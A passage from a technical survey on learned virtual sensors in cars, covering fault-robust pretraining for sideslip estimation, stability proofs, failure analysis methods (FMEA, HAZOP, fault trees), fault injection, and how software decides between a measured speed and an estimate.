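3. Pass the corrupted window through an encoder, a transformer that converts it into 10,240 numbers. A second network then tries to reconstruct the original readings from these numbers.
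4. Adjust both networks to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction, counting only the corrupted readings.
5. Discard the second network and freeze the encoder, so that its parameters no longer change. Train a small output network to estimate lateral velocity from the encoder's numbers.

The software corrupts the readings in three ways, which it calls masks, and applies each to a third of the training examples. Suppose the yaw rate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 degrees per second, and its true value is 15:

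- The mean mask replaces the reading with 0.
- The bias mask adds a constant offset of up to three standard deviations in either direction. With an offset of 12, the reading becomes 27.
- The noise mask adds a different random error to each reading, with a standard deviation of 10.

The encoder receives no label showing which readings are wrong. To reconstruct the yaw rate, it has to learn how yaw rate relates to steering angle, sideways acceleration and the other signals. The final step uses healthy data, and freezing the encoder prevents this step from overwriting what the encoder has learned about faults.

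### Results on a seen and an unseen track

Brandt and colleagues first tested the networks' estimates of lateral velocity on recordings of a 1963 Corvette Grand Sport driven by expert drivers. They trained the networks on five recordings from a 2013 event in Monterey, then tested them on another recording from that event and five from a different track.

They compared the pretrained network with two others. A baseline had the same design but learned to estimate lateral velocity directly from healthy data. Another network had pretraining with the mean mask only, which is close to the usual method for this kind of data. The researchers corrupted one signal at a time:

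| Fault | In pretraining? | Result for the network pretrained with all three masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Better than the baseline on the seen track, about equal on the unseen one |
| Noise, 0.4 standard deviations | Yes | Slightly better than the baseline |
| Signal replaced by its mean | Yes | Robust, but the network trained only on this fault did best |
| Offset of one standard deviation | Yes | Best of the three |
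| Signal doubled | No | Robust on both tracks |

The result for the doubled signal matters most because no one can train a network on every possible fault. It probably arises because scaling resembles bias over a short window. For example, doubling a yaw rate of 15 degrees per second is the same as adding an offset of 15 degrees per second. In tests of different mask combinations, networks trained without the bias mask were much less consistent under both faults.

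Pretraining on one kind of fault can also make a network worse at handling another. On the unseen track, the network pretrained with only the mean mask performed worse under offsets than the baseline, which had no preparation for faults.

However, the baseline's training included no faults, so the comparison doesn't show whether pretraining is better than simply adding faults to ordinary training. The data also leave out cases that matter for a failing car. None of the 11 inputs was a wheel speed or the forward speed. The researchers also excluded a recording with engine trouble and one in which the car spun, even though sideslip estimates are most important when a car is about to spin.

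The extra robustness did not reduce accuracy on healthy data in this test, but Brandt and colleagues found that it did in the later MuViS-C benchmark. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) proved in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable for simpler estimators. They studied how a sensor becoming noisier than expected affects linear filters that correct a prediction with each new reading.

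In one example, a quantity shrinks by 10% at each step and then receives a random push with a variance of 1, while each reading has noise with a variance of 1. The most accurate filter moves its prediction 60% of the way towards each reading and has a mean squared error of 0.60. A filter that moves its prediction only 40% of the way has an error of 0.73. If the variance of the reading noise rises to 4, the 40% filter becomes more accurate, with an error of 1.4 compared with 1.8 for the 60% filter. The proof covers noise and linear filters, so it doesn't determine how large the trade-off is for a neural network with a biased input.

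### The Lexus experiment

For the closed-loop test, Brandt and colleagues raced a modified 2019 Lexus LC 500 autonomously on a skidpad, an open paved area for testing how cars handle. The controller used the network's sideslip estimate, instead of a physical sideslip sensor, to keep the car on a planned path. The track limits existed only in software, and a safety driver sat in the car.

While the car was driving, the researchers corrupted one wheel-speed signal at a time by adding heavy noise, adding an offset or replacing the signal with its mean. With the pretrained network, the sideslip estimate remained good and the car followed a stable path under all three faults. With the baseline, the safety driver had to intervene after a few seconds of autonomous driving on the first attempt. On the second attempt, the car completed more of the test but followed an unstable path and crossed the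 virtual track limits.

The effect on the baseline's sideslip estimate depended heavily on the kind of fault. An offset in the wheel speed shifted the estimate substantially, and noise caused occasional jumps. Replacing the wheel speed with its mean had little effect, perhaps because the true wheel speed stayed fairly close to the mean on this course. A signal stuck at zero would have been a harder test.

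The researchers then corrupted the yaw rate, steering angle and forward speed signals. The pretrained network coped with the first two, but the car became unstable with this network as well when the forward-speed signal failed. In these runs, the baseline calculated estimates in parallel without controlling the car. Its estimates were even worse than the network's when forward speed failed, but this doesn't show how the car would have driven using them.

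Sideslip depends heavily on forward speed. For small angles at constant speed, it changes at a rate of approximately

d*β*/d*t* = *a*ᵧ / *v*ₓ − *ψ̇*

where *a*ᵧ is the sideways acceleration and *ψ̇* is the yaw rate. In a steady bend at 20 m/s, with a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² and a yaw rate of 0.4 rad/s, the two terms cancel. If the speed signal reads 16 m/s, the result is 0.1 rad/s, or almost 6 degrees of imaginary sliding every second. The network doesn't have to use this equation, but its inputs obey the same physics.

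The four wheel speeds should have helped the network detect the wrong forward speed, but they are a poor guide to the car's speed when the wheels slip near the limit of grip. Brandt and colleagues note that their pretraining gives every signal and fault equal weight, and suggest giving more weight to those that matter most. They have not yet tested whether this would fix the problem with forward speed.

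This is the most relevant failure in the experiment for a car that has lost its speed sensor. Even if the car has a replacement speed signal, any error in that signal would pass through the sideslip estimate into the steering.

### How much one car can show

The two failed baseline runs are more informative than the successful ones, because one failure shows that an estimator can make a car unstable when one of its inputs is wrong, while a few successes can't show that failures are rare. Ten independent runs without a failure would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 such runs.

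The comparison between the two networks is also based on few runs. If each had made two runs, with one network failing both and the other passing both, a split in that direction would occur by chance one time in six. But the recorded sideslip estimates support the researchers' explanation, since the baseline's estimate moved away from the true angle when they injected the offset, so it is reasonable to conclude that pretraining helped on this car.

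The Lexus experiment did not test whether a learned estimator still works on a different production car, though Schäfke and colleagues studied this for lateral velocity. The skidpad also had no other traffic, and the car was racing close to its limits, whereas a car making an emergency stop on a motorway would normally be controlled to stay well within them. Staying within those limits should make estimation easier, but wet roads, hills and heavy loads would make it harder.

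The experiment also did not test the switch from a failed sensor to the estimate, because the car used the estimate from the start and the sideslip sensor did not fail during the drive. In a real failure, the controller might act on bad readings for a fraction of a second and then receive an estimate that differs from the last good reading. If a speed signal jumped by 2 m/s at the switch, the controller could brake or accelerate suddenly.

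### A physical model as a backup in the loop

Another way to protect the loop is to switch to an estimator that doesn't use the faulty signal. *Ensuring the Reliability of Virtual Sensors Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Sieberg and Schramm, 2022) tested this in simulation for the roll angle, which is how far the car's body leans sideways. The estimate was used to control active anti-roll bars and adjustable dampers. A recurrent network calculated the roll angle from steering angle, speed and yaw rate, while a physical model used sideways acceleration.

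The car drove around a circle with a radius of 100 m at 90 km/h while the researchers corrupted the steering signal. They made it drift by 3.5 degrees per second, shifted it by 165 degrees for five seconds, or removed it. During the shift, the network got the direction of the car's lean wrong. In all three cases, the software detected that the network's inputs were unlike its training data and relied on the physical model, which the fault did not affect.

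The controller always received the protected estimate, so the simulation doesn't show how the car would have behaved with the network alone. The faults, such as a steering offset of 165 degrees, were also easy to separate from normal driving. A small offset that looked like ordinary driving would be harder to detect. The physical model would be wrong if the sideways accelerometer failed.

### Proving that a loop is stable

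A mathematical proof can cover every situation a car might meet, provided that its assumptions hold, whereas tests can cover only some. *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems* (Hilgert and Schwung, 2025) presents such a proof for control loops that contain a recurrent virtual sensor. The proof concerns global asymptotic stability, which means that the system returns to its resting state from any starting point.

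The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity *V* that behaves somewhat like energy. It is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. If *V* gets smaller at every step, the system must eventually come to rest. Finding such a function is difficult for a loop that includes a neural network.

An established theorem helps when the loop consists of linear equations and simple curves such as tanh, each of which acts on one signal at a time and has limits on its steepness. Common recurrent networks don't have this form. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the new memory *h* is a mixture of the old memory and a candidate *h̃*:

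*h*ₖ = (1 − *z*ₖ)*h*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ*h̃*ₖ

The gate *z*ₖ changes with the input, so the network multiplies one changing signal by another, which the theorem does not allow. Hilgert and Schwung therefore replaced the changing gate with a weight that is fixed after training:

*h*ₖ = (1 − *w*)*h̃*ₖ + *wh*ₖ₋₁

They also changed another gate so that the network adds its signal instead of multiplying by it. Software can then search for a suitable *V* by solving a set of matrix inequalities. If it finds a solution, the loop is stable. If it doesn't, the loop may still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

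The changes did not appear to reduce accuracy much. On the standard task of predicting how much longer jet engines will last, the modified network's average RMSE was 20.7, compared with 19.4 for a GRU and 21.2 for an LSTM. These differences were smaller than the typical variation between training trials of the modified network.

Hilgert and Schwung's worked example is a control loop for an industrial boiler. It consists of a linear model of the boiler, a conventional controller with limits on its output and a virtual sensor with three hidden neurons. They confirmed with a solver that the loop is stable, within the solver's numerical precision.

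A car would fit these assumptions poorly. Tyre forces stop growing in proportion to slip near the limit of grip, so a linear model would be wrong in the situations where the Lexus became unstable. The car's response to steering also changes with speed. Large networks are difficult to check because the number of terms in the matrix inequalities grows with the square of the network's memory size.

A stable control loop can still hold the car at the wrong speed. If a cruise controller's speed estimate always reads 5 km/h too low, the car can settle smoothly at 5 km/h above the set speed.

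The proof assumes that the network receives the system's true signals, so it doesn't cover faulty inputs. A constant offset would usually move the point at which the loop settles. A stuck signal would cut one of the connections through which the network responds to the system, creating a different loop whose stability the original proof doesn't cover.

Engineers could repeat the calculation for each fault, for instance with the forward-speed input fixed at a constant value. They could also recheck the condition of Dean and colleagues by injecting each fault and measuring again how large the error is and how quickly it grows. They would also need to check the changeover, because switching between two loops can cause instability even if each is stable on its own.

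## How are the ways a virtual sensor can fail analysed?

Engineers need a list of possible faults before they can test how a car responds to each one, and they have three long-established methods for making it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they consider how each part of a system could fail and work out the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event and trace its causes. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they use prompts called guide words to find ways a value could deviate from what the designers intended. All three methods predate modern machine learning, and engineers have mostly used them to look for broken parts and design mistakes, but a learned estimator can be badly wrong even when every part works and the software runs exactly as written.

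### From parts to effects

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each component, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. For example, if the wire to a wheel-speed sensor breaks, the pulses stop and the wheel seems to have locked. The anti-lock controller may then release that wheel's brake. Engineers usually rank the failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are.

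A neural network doesn't fit this scheme well. Even the small speed network that Freydin and Or tested has thousands of parameters, none with a failure mode of its own. The practical solution is to treat the network as a single component and list the wrong outputs it could produce. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) does this for software that reads traffic signs. One entry in its list is reading a 60 km/h limit as 120 km/h, which could cause dangerous speeding.

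In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of a virtual speed sensor, an entry might be "reads 100 km/h when the car is travelling at 120 km/h on rough concrete". The cause could be that all the training drives were on smooth asphalt. An FMEA for a learned component therefore has to list gaps in the training data, wrong training labels and unfamiliar driving conditions as causes, as well as hardware faults.

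### Guide words

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry, where engineers applied words such as "more" and "less" to the flow and pressure in pipes. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts the method to self-driving cars. It reinterprets the original words to apply to objects in a scene, so that "as well as" means detecting something that isn't there. It also adds "intermittent", for an object that the software detects, loses and detects again.

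The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, illustrates "late" and "intermittent" failures. The software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact. In the seconds before that, it repeatedly changed its classification of her and discarded the record of her movement each time. At one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes instead of across the road. The changing classification did so much harm because of how the rest of the software used it, so analysts have to know the whole design and not just the estimator.

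Some deviations are easy to catch. If a forward-facing sensor reports a negative distance, the object would have to be inside or behind the car, so a simple check can reject the value. But such checks are easy to forget. Molloy and McDermid recall a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

None of the ten guide words specifically covers a frozen value, so an analyst might put it under "late" or overlook it. The table applies the same approach to a virtual speed sensor and a virtual distance sensor, and adds a row for frozen values.

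| Failure | Speed estimate: example cause and effect | Distance estimate: example cause and effect | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Uncorrected climb; gap too long, anti-lock controller brakes too little | Low sports car taken for a taller car; car follows too closely and brakes late | Compare with a value from other signals | Widen safety margins, change source if the difference persists |
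| Too low | All wheels slip; gap too short, anti-lock controller brakes too hard | Lorry taken for a car; needless braking | As above | As above |
| Late | Long input window; reads too high during braking | Overloaded image processor; late braking | Time stamp on each value | Predict forward briefly, keep a longer gap |
| Frozen | Software resends its last result; controller misses changes in speed | Camera repeats an image; controller misses braking ahead | Message counter, comparison with acceleration | Discard the value, predict from the last good one, begin a stop |
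| Noisy | Rough road; jerky braking | One-pixel errors on a distant car; jerky braking, false closing speeds | Scatter of recent values | Smooth the signal, keep a longer gap to allow for the delay |
| Plausible but wrong | Tyres or road unlike the training data; wrong gap without warning | Car on the upper deck of a transporter; gap too short without warning | Independent sensor, check for unfamiliar inputs | Slow down, stop if nothing can confirm the value |
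| Object missing or invented | Does not apply | Glare hides a car, or a reflection looks like one; no braking, or braking for nothing | Second type of sensor, several images in a row | Treat unconfirmed space as occupied, slow gently while checking |

### The dangerous direction depends on the function

In adaptive cruise control, overestimating the distance or underestimating the car's own speed brings the car too close to the vehicle ahead. The opposite errors leave a longer gap. The main consequence Molloy and McDermid list for this on a motorway is that another vehicle cuts in.

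Overestimating the car's speed can be very dangerous in anti-lock braking. A controller with a target slip of 20% sets each wheel's target speed at 0.8 times the car's estimated speed. If the estimate is 25% too high, the target is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 times the true speed, which is the speed of a freely rolling wheel, so the controller would release the brakes completely. In cruise control that keeps a gap of 1.2 seconds plus 1 m, the same error at 120 km/h would only lengthen the gap from 41 to 51 m.

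Underestimating speed is the dangerous error when a car has to stop at a particular place, such as a lay-by. Braking at 2 m/s² from 120 km/h takes 278 m. If the speed estimate is 10% too low, the software calculates 225 m and starts braking 53 m too late.

Designers can't make a speed estimate safe for every function by biasing it in one direction. The estimator could instead output a range. Cruise control could use the upper end to set its following distance, but neither end is safe for anti-lock braking if the range is wide.

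These directions are easy to get wrong. In their supplementary table for automatic emergency braking, Molloy and McDermid list an overestimated distance as a cause of braking too early and an underestimated one as a cause of braking too late. The two are swapped, but their table for cruise control has them the right way round.

### A fault tree for "no usable speed value"

A fault tree connects an unwanted event to its causes through gates. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. Here is a small tree for a car that has wheel-speed sensors and a virtual speed sensor as a backup:

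- The controller receives no usable speed value if **any** of these happens:
  - **Both** sources become unusable separately:
    - the measured speed, because the sensors lose power, their messages don't arrive **or** all the wheels slip
    - **and** the estimate, because an input is missing or wrong, the processor stops **or** the network performs badly in this situation
  - One source is good, but the selection software chooses the other one **or** switches too late
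  - A single event disables both sources

The entry "the network performs badly" would be unusual in a conventional tree, which normally contains hardware failures and leaves out software errors. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues for including it. His example is from aviation, a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A network whose parameters no longer change always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors aren't random in the way that hardware failures are. But the inputs occur with certain frequencies, which gives the network a probability of failure:

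*P*(failure) = Σ *P*(*x*), summed over every input *x* that the network gets wrong

The failure probability thus depends on where the car drives as well as on the network. If a speed network fails only on cobbles, and cobbles make up 2% of all driving, its failure probability is 2% on average, but it could be close to 100% for someone who lives in a cobbled old town.

Repeating a measurement may not help much either. Pai's system examines 12 images and reports a sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the system misses about one sign in 20,000. But successive images of the same sign look very similar, so if glare makes the network miss the sign in one image, it will probably miss it in the next ones too. In the extreme case, the network detects a sign in either all 12 images or none, and the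 system misses 10% of signs.

Pai also corrected an earlier fault tree that had treated a missing warning as the loss of the warning system, although a warning can be missing while the whole system is running. Engineers need to analyse the two cases separately in a car too, because software that detects the loss of its speed signal can begin a stop, whereas an undetected error in the signal is passed directly to the brakes.

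### When one event disables both sources

The AND gate in the tree offers protection only if its two branches are independent. Schmid's German doctoral thesis on fail-operational cars, *Sicherheitsanalysen von Fail-Operational-Systemen für einen Nachweis nach ISO 26262* (2021), distinguishes two ways this independence can fail. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both the main system and its backup. In a cascading failure, the fault spreads from one to the other, for example when a broken speed sensor feeds its bad reading to the estimator that should replace it.

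According to Schmid, engineers have to prove independence, as well as the behaviour after a fault, its timing, the switching logic and a sufficiently low risk from random hardware failures. He notes that the usual methods for analysing common causes of failure were designed for small pairs of redundant elements, but a fail-operational car may need two complete, independent chains from sensing to control.

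**Electronics.** Several shared parts can disable a sensor and its virtual replacement together:

- *Power supply.* If one fuse protects the wheel-speed sensors and the accelerometer, a short circuit can remove both the measurement and the estimator's main input.
- *Data bus.* The bus is the shared wiring that carries messages between control units. A faulty unit that transmits constantly can block the messages from every sensor on it.
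- *Clock.* If the clock measures the time between two teeth on a wheel's ring as 1% too short, the wheel speed comes out 1% too high. A backup that times the rotation of the electric motor with the same clock has the same error, so the residual stays at zero.
- *Processor.* An overload can delay both values, and a crash can stop both.

A second fuse, bus, clock or processor removes the corresponding weakness but adds some of the hardware the virtual sensor was meant to save. Running the same network on two processors doesn't protect against errors in the network, because both copies give the same wrong answer.

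Suppose a car brakes on ice at 20 m/s and all four wheels turn at a speed corresponding to 14 m/s. The four wheel-speed sensors work correctly and agree, so a majority vote would confirm the wrong speed. An estimator that relies on the wheels or on an electric car's motor would probably be wrong too. An accelerometer can reveal the error because it measures the deceleration of the car itself. If the wheel signals fall by 6 m/s in half a second, they correspond to braking at 12 m/s², which is more than tyres normally achieve even on dry asphalt and many times what ice allows.

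An analysis that considers only broken parts would miss this case. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) classify camera, lidar and radar faults in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They explain that ISO 26262 covers hardware, calibration and software faults, while ISO 21448 covers weather and other outside conditions that exceed a working sensor's abilities. A virtual sensor needs both kinds of analysis, especially because both kinds of problem can occur together.

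Fog reduces the contrast of camera images and scatters the light from lidar, so neither sensor is a good backup for the other in fog. Fog affects radar much less, but dirt or water on the radar's cover weakens its signal. A spray of slush could therefore impair all three sensors, even though they work on different physical principles. Possenti and colleagues found no earlier systematic catalogue of how different kinds of fault interact, and they give such combinations their own category. Molloy and McDermid expect many common-cause failures in perception systems but left the analysis of these failures to later work.

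A network can also learn the errors of the sensor it later replaces, if that sensor supplied the training labels. Suppose the labels are wheel-based speeds, calculated with an assumed rolling radius of 0.32 m, but the test car's radius is 0.31 m. At a true speed of 116 km/h, the label is then 120 km/h, and the network learns to give 120. In a car with the same tyres, the sensor and the estimate agree, so the residual doesn't show the error. When the sensor fails, the network's estimate still has the same 3% error.

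Wheel slip can make the training labels wrong. If the wheels lock in some of the training drives, labels taken from wheel speed will show a sliding car as almost stationary, and the network will learn this error. Tests that use the same labels would count the error as correct. An independent reference, such as the precise satellite receiver that Freydin and Or used, avoids this, but it has to cover the conditions in which the original sensor is wrong, including skids.

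### Describing a sensor's errors by type, size and timing

Fault trees treat a component as either working or failed, but a virtual sensor's errors vary in size and duration. Jäger, Kirchheim and colleagues, in *Multi-Dimensional Failure Modeling for Shared Data in Cooperative Systems* (2020), use four levels of description:

- *Arbitrary:* nothing is known about the errors.
- *Bounded:* the error never exceeds a stated limit, such as 2 m.
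- *Modelled:* the description also gives further details, such as how often errors of each size occur.
- *None:* the sensor is perfect.

Their own model is of the third kind. It treats the total error at time step *k*, when the true value is *o*, as a sum over *N* types of failure:

*f*(*k*, *o*) = Σ *s*ₙ(*k*, *o*) · *p*ₙ((*k* − *k*₀)/*K*ₙ) · *m*ₙ(*k*, *o*)

Here *s*ₙ is 1 while failure type *n* is active and 0 otherwise. The pattern *p*ₙ describes how the error develops over its duration *K*ₙ, starting at step *k*₀. The size *m*ₙ is random, and its average and spread can depend on time and the true value. This is useful for distances estimated from camera images, because the errors grow as the object gets further away.

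Suppose fog makes a distance estimate drift steadily upwards over 10 steps, to a final error of 6 m. After five steps, the pattern value is 0.5, so the drift adds 3 m of error. If random noise contributes −0.4 m at that moment, the total error is 2.6 m. A controller that receives this description can check in advance whether it could tolerate such errors, and reject the estimate if not.

Jäger and colleagues extract a sensor's failure types automatically by comparing its output with the true values. They tested this on a lane-detection system in a simulated one-tenth-scale car. The model predicted the size of the errors well on tracks that were not used to build it, and better than the simpler statistical models they tried.

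The model assumes that failure types are independent and that their effects add up. This doesn't always hold. For instance, a frozen sensor has no noise, so adding ordinary noise to a frozen value would describe it wrongly. The method can also learn only from errors that occurred in the recordings, so a year of driving without snow can't be used to model errors in snow.

### Injecting faults in simulation

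Fault injection shows how a complete system responds to the faults on the list. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) tested an early version of openpilot, driver-assistance software from Comma.ai that combines adaptive cruise control with lane keeping. The software has since changed a great deal, but the experiment's design is still instructive.

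The researchers first defined three hazards, which were getting too close to the vehicle ahead, stopping with no vehicle ahead, and leaving the lane. They then worked out when a command to accelerate, brake or steer would be dangerous. For example, failing to brake is dangerous when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead. The simulator injected faults when such conditions arose. They ran 5,640 of these guided tests across five scenarios, and another 5,640 in which the faults began at random times.

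In 3,678 of the guided tests, the conditions arose and the fault took effect. A hazard followed in 1,316 (36%) of them. The rate for random timing was 29%, so choosing the moment helped somewhat. But nearly all the random faults took effect, so the random tests produced more hazards in total (1,634). In the guided tests, 31% of the hazards occurred without any alert to the driver.

The results for the guided tests varied greatly with the signal:

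| Signal with the fault | Faults that took effect | Share that led to a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Car's own speed | 138 | 8% |
| Steering angle | 190 | 31% |
| Radar | 714 | 29% |
| Distance from the camera | 557 | 0% |
| Distance from radar and camera | 557 | 27% |

The cruise control relied mainly on radar, so errors in the camera's distance hardly mattered. This explains the zero for camera distance, which is therefore not evidence of a robust backup. For the same reason, the camera did not prevent collisions when the radar was faulty. Even a good distance estimate can't protect the car if the controller doesn't switch to it.

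When radar data disappeared completely, openpilot alerted the driver and stopped controlling the car without slowing it down first. This response is fail-safe only if a driver is ready to take over.

The 8% for speed is only weak evidence that speed errors are harmless. Rubaiyat and colleagues added random offsets that could put the reading anywhere from zero to twice the cruising speed. They did not test a small, steady error or a gradual drift, which a virtual sensor might produce instead.

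### Injecting faults on a test bench

A simulation may not reproduce the delays and electrical behaviour of real control units. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a real control unit to a computer that simulates the rest of the car in real time. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a test bench that alters messages on the data bus without changing the software under test. The engineers record a fault-free "golden run", repeat the drive with a fault, such as multiplying the vehicle-speed signal by a constant, and compare the two recordings.

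Faults can also start inside the computer. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench that delays sensor data, shifts the assumed position and angle of sensors, and flips individual bits in the main processor and graphics chip. Flipping bits could show whether one computing fault corrupts both the virtual sensor's estimate and the software that monitors it.

Engineers also need a rule for deciding whether the system has passed. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026) gives an example for a petrol engine with implausible pedal or throttle signals. The engine speed must not exceed the demanded speed by more than 10% for longer than half a second. A similar rule for a virtual speed sensor could limit the size of the error after a fault and how long a larger error may last.

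In the study, the test bench automatically picked out the recordings that broke a requirement, and a language model then identified the fault. The best models were right 81.6% of the time across six classes of injected fault. This method could help engineers sort through thousands of test runs, but it would be too unreliable to be the only way to find the cause of a safety problem.

### Failures that nobody can list in advance

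The number of possible fault combinations quickly becomes too large to test in full. Possenti and colleagues published a toolkit with 94 fault-injection routines for cameras, lidar and radar, each with four severity levels. Testing every pair of different routines at every combination of severities would take about 70,000 runs, even without varying the timing, road or traffic.

A learned component is harder to analyse because nobody has written down the rule it follows. Engineers can check a formula's terms for missing cases, but they can't tell from a network's parameters which roads, loads or lighting conditions will cause errors. Guide words help only if someone thinks of the right situation. Abboush and colleagues similarly point out that thresholds engineers set by hand in the test tools can't detect failure modes that nobody anticipated.

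A virtual sensor's wrong outputs are easier to cover than their causes. A speed estimate can be too high, too low, late, frozen, noisy or absent. Engineers can inject each of these errors without knowing what might produce it, and find out how large an error the car tolerates and for how long. These tests don't establish how often such errors will occur on the road, or whether the car will detect them.

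The list also goes out of date. Molloy and McDermid point out that a software update can change a car's behaviour overnight. A retrained network in the update may fail on a road where the old version worked, even though the hardware is unchanged.

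## How does the car decide whether to trust the sensor, the estimate or neither?

A car with both a measured and an estimated speed has to decide many times a second which one to use. Comparing the two can show that something is wrong, but the software needs a third source of information to tell which value is wrong. Once the sensor is out of use, the car can no longer check the estimate against it, so it needs another way to detect errors in the estimate.

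### One fault from start to finish

Suppose cruise control is holding a car at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) when its wheel-based speed measurement starts to drift upwards by 0.5 m/s every second. The controller keeps the reading at 120 km/h, so the car itself slows down at 0.5 m/s². A virtual sensor that uses other signals estimates the speed with a typical error of 0.3 m/s. The software tracks the residual

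*r* = *v*_measured − *v*_estimated

and treats anything above 1.2 m/s, four times the typical error, as suspicious. Leaving out the noise, the fault develops as follows:

| Time | Residual | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | The drift begins |
| 2.4 s | 1.2 m/s | The residual reaches the threshold |
| 2.7 s | 1.35 m/s | The residual has stayed above the threshold for 0.3 s, so the software declares a fault |
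| 2.7 s | 1.35 m/s | The accelerometer has recorded steady slowing while the measured speed stayed constant, so the software rejects the measured speed |
| 2.7–4.7 s | – | The controller moves gradually to the estimate |
| After 4.7 s | – | The car limits its speed or begins to stop |

The 0.3-second wait keeps a single bad reading from triggering the switch. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an autonomous racing car with a similar rule. Its software reacts only if more than a set share of the readings in a sliding window exceed the limit.

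At the moment of the switch, the estimate is 1.35 m/s below the measured speed. If the controller changed over at once, it would register a sudden loss of speed and accelerate. The software can avoid this by adding the difference *d* to the estimate and fading it out over *T* seconds:

*v*_used = *v*_estimated + *d*(1 − *t*/*T*)

With *T* = 2 s, the correction shrinks by about 0.7 m/s every second. A longer fade is smoother but keeps some of the faulty sensor's error in the loop for longer, so anti-lock braking would need a much shorter fade.

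Other faults take more or less time to detect. If the reading drops to zero, the residual jumps to 33 m/s immediately. If it freezes at 120 km/h, there is no residual while the car holds that speed. If the car then brakes at 2 m/s², the residual reaches the threshold after 0.6 seconds. The car can therefore detect the frozen sensor only after its speed starts to change, which is also when it starts to need the sensor.

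### Missed faults and false alarms

A lower threshold catches faults sooner but causes more false alarms. The table shows how often the estimate's ordinary errors would exceed each threshold if those errors followed a bell curve and the software made 20 independent checks a second. It also shows how long two drifts would take to reach each threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms | Drift of 0.5 m/s per second | Drift of 0.1 m/s per second |
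|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m/s | 194 an hour | 1.8 s | 9 s |
| 1.2 m/s | 4.6 an hour | 2.4 s | 12 s |
| 1.5 m/s | One in 24 hours | 3.0 s | 15 s |
| 1.8 m/s | One in 7,000 hours | 3.6 s | 18 s |

A steady error below the threshold may never cause a lasting alarm. Errors are also correlated from one check to the next, because a rough road can make the estimate inaccurate for minutes. An inaccurate estimator is a poor fault detector as well as a poor replacement, because the threshold has to be set well above its normal error. The vibration-based speed network that Freydin and Or tested had an RMSE of 1.08 m/s on good roads. A threshold of four times that would be 4.3 m/s, or about 16 km/h, so quite serious faults would go undetected.

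Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, measured this trade-off on recordings from a truck engine. They injected five types of fault into five sensors, such as those for intake pressure and air flow. The software examined 20 operating points at a time and either named the faulty sensor and the type of fault or made no diagnosis. They compared five ways of finding the faulty sensor:

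| Method | Faulty groups without a diagnosis | Healthy groups diagnosed as faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether replacing a reading improves other predictions | 22.7% | 6.7% |
| Choose the sensor with the largest prediction error | 22.0% | 6.8% |
| Allow for correlations between the errors | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Principal-component reconstruction | 25.4% | 11.5% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | 36.9% | 3.0% |

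Which method is best depends on how common faults are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 groups contain a fault. The replacement test would diagnose faults in about 77 of them, but also in about 660 healthy groups, so about nine out of ten diagnoses would be false. The method that allows for correlations would diagnose faults in 63 of the faulty groups and only 20 healthy ones. It would miss more faults, but a car that stopped on the hard shoulder at every diagnosis would make far fewer needless stops with this method.

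All the false diagnoses in the replacement test came from two of the three repetitions at one set of three engine speeds, which the models had not seen in training. In those two runs, the software diagnosed a fault in about 70% of the healthy groups. A model that is wrong in unfamiliar conditions produces the same residual as a broken sensor.

### Finding the faulty source

If the measured speed is 120 km/h and the estimate is 110 km/h, the residual is 10 km/h whichever is wrong. Both may be wrong, or the sensor's fault may have affected the estimate too, as could happen in the anti-lock braking networks.

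When the sensor and the estimate disagree, a third value can show which one to trust. If a satellite receiver gives 119 km/h, close to the measured speed, the measured speed is probably right. This works only if the sources fail independently. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (2026) also points out that comparing estimators requires several reliable ones and becomes impractical as their number grows.

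The autonomous racing car's software compares the speed from an external sensor with the speeds from the front wheels and an estimator. If both differences are large, the external sensor is probably faulty, and if only the wheel speed differs, the wheels are probably slipping. But the software triggers an emergency stop in either case. This is reasonable on a racetrack, but on a motorway it would be better to identify the faulty source and continue with the others for a while.

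A physical law can do the job of a third sensor. If a radar measures the distance to a fixed post, the rate at which the distance changes gives the car's speed, and the rate at which the speed changes has to match the accelerometer. Verma and Bernstein (2023), in *Real-Time Kinematics-Based Sensor-Fault Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, extended this to a car that turns. Let **r** be the car's position relative to a fixed point, as the radar measures it along the car's own axes, and **ω** its turning rate. The car's velocity is then

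**V** = d**r**/d*t* + **ω** × **r**

The software also calculates the velocity without the gyroscope, by using a magnetometer (an electronic compass) to convert the radar positions into fixed map directions. The two results should agree. Two further checks compare the accelerometer's reading with the acceleration calculated from the radar, once with the gyroscope and once with the magnetometer. Each sensor takes part in a different combination of checks, so the pattern of failed checks identifies it:

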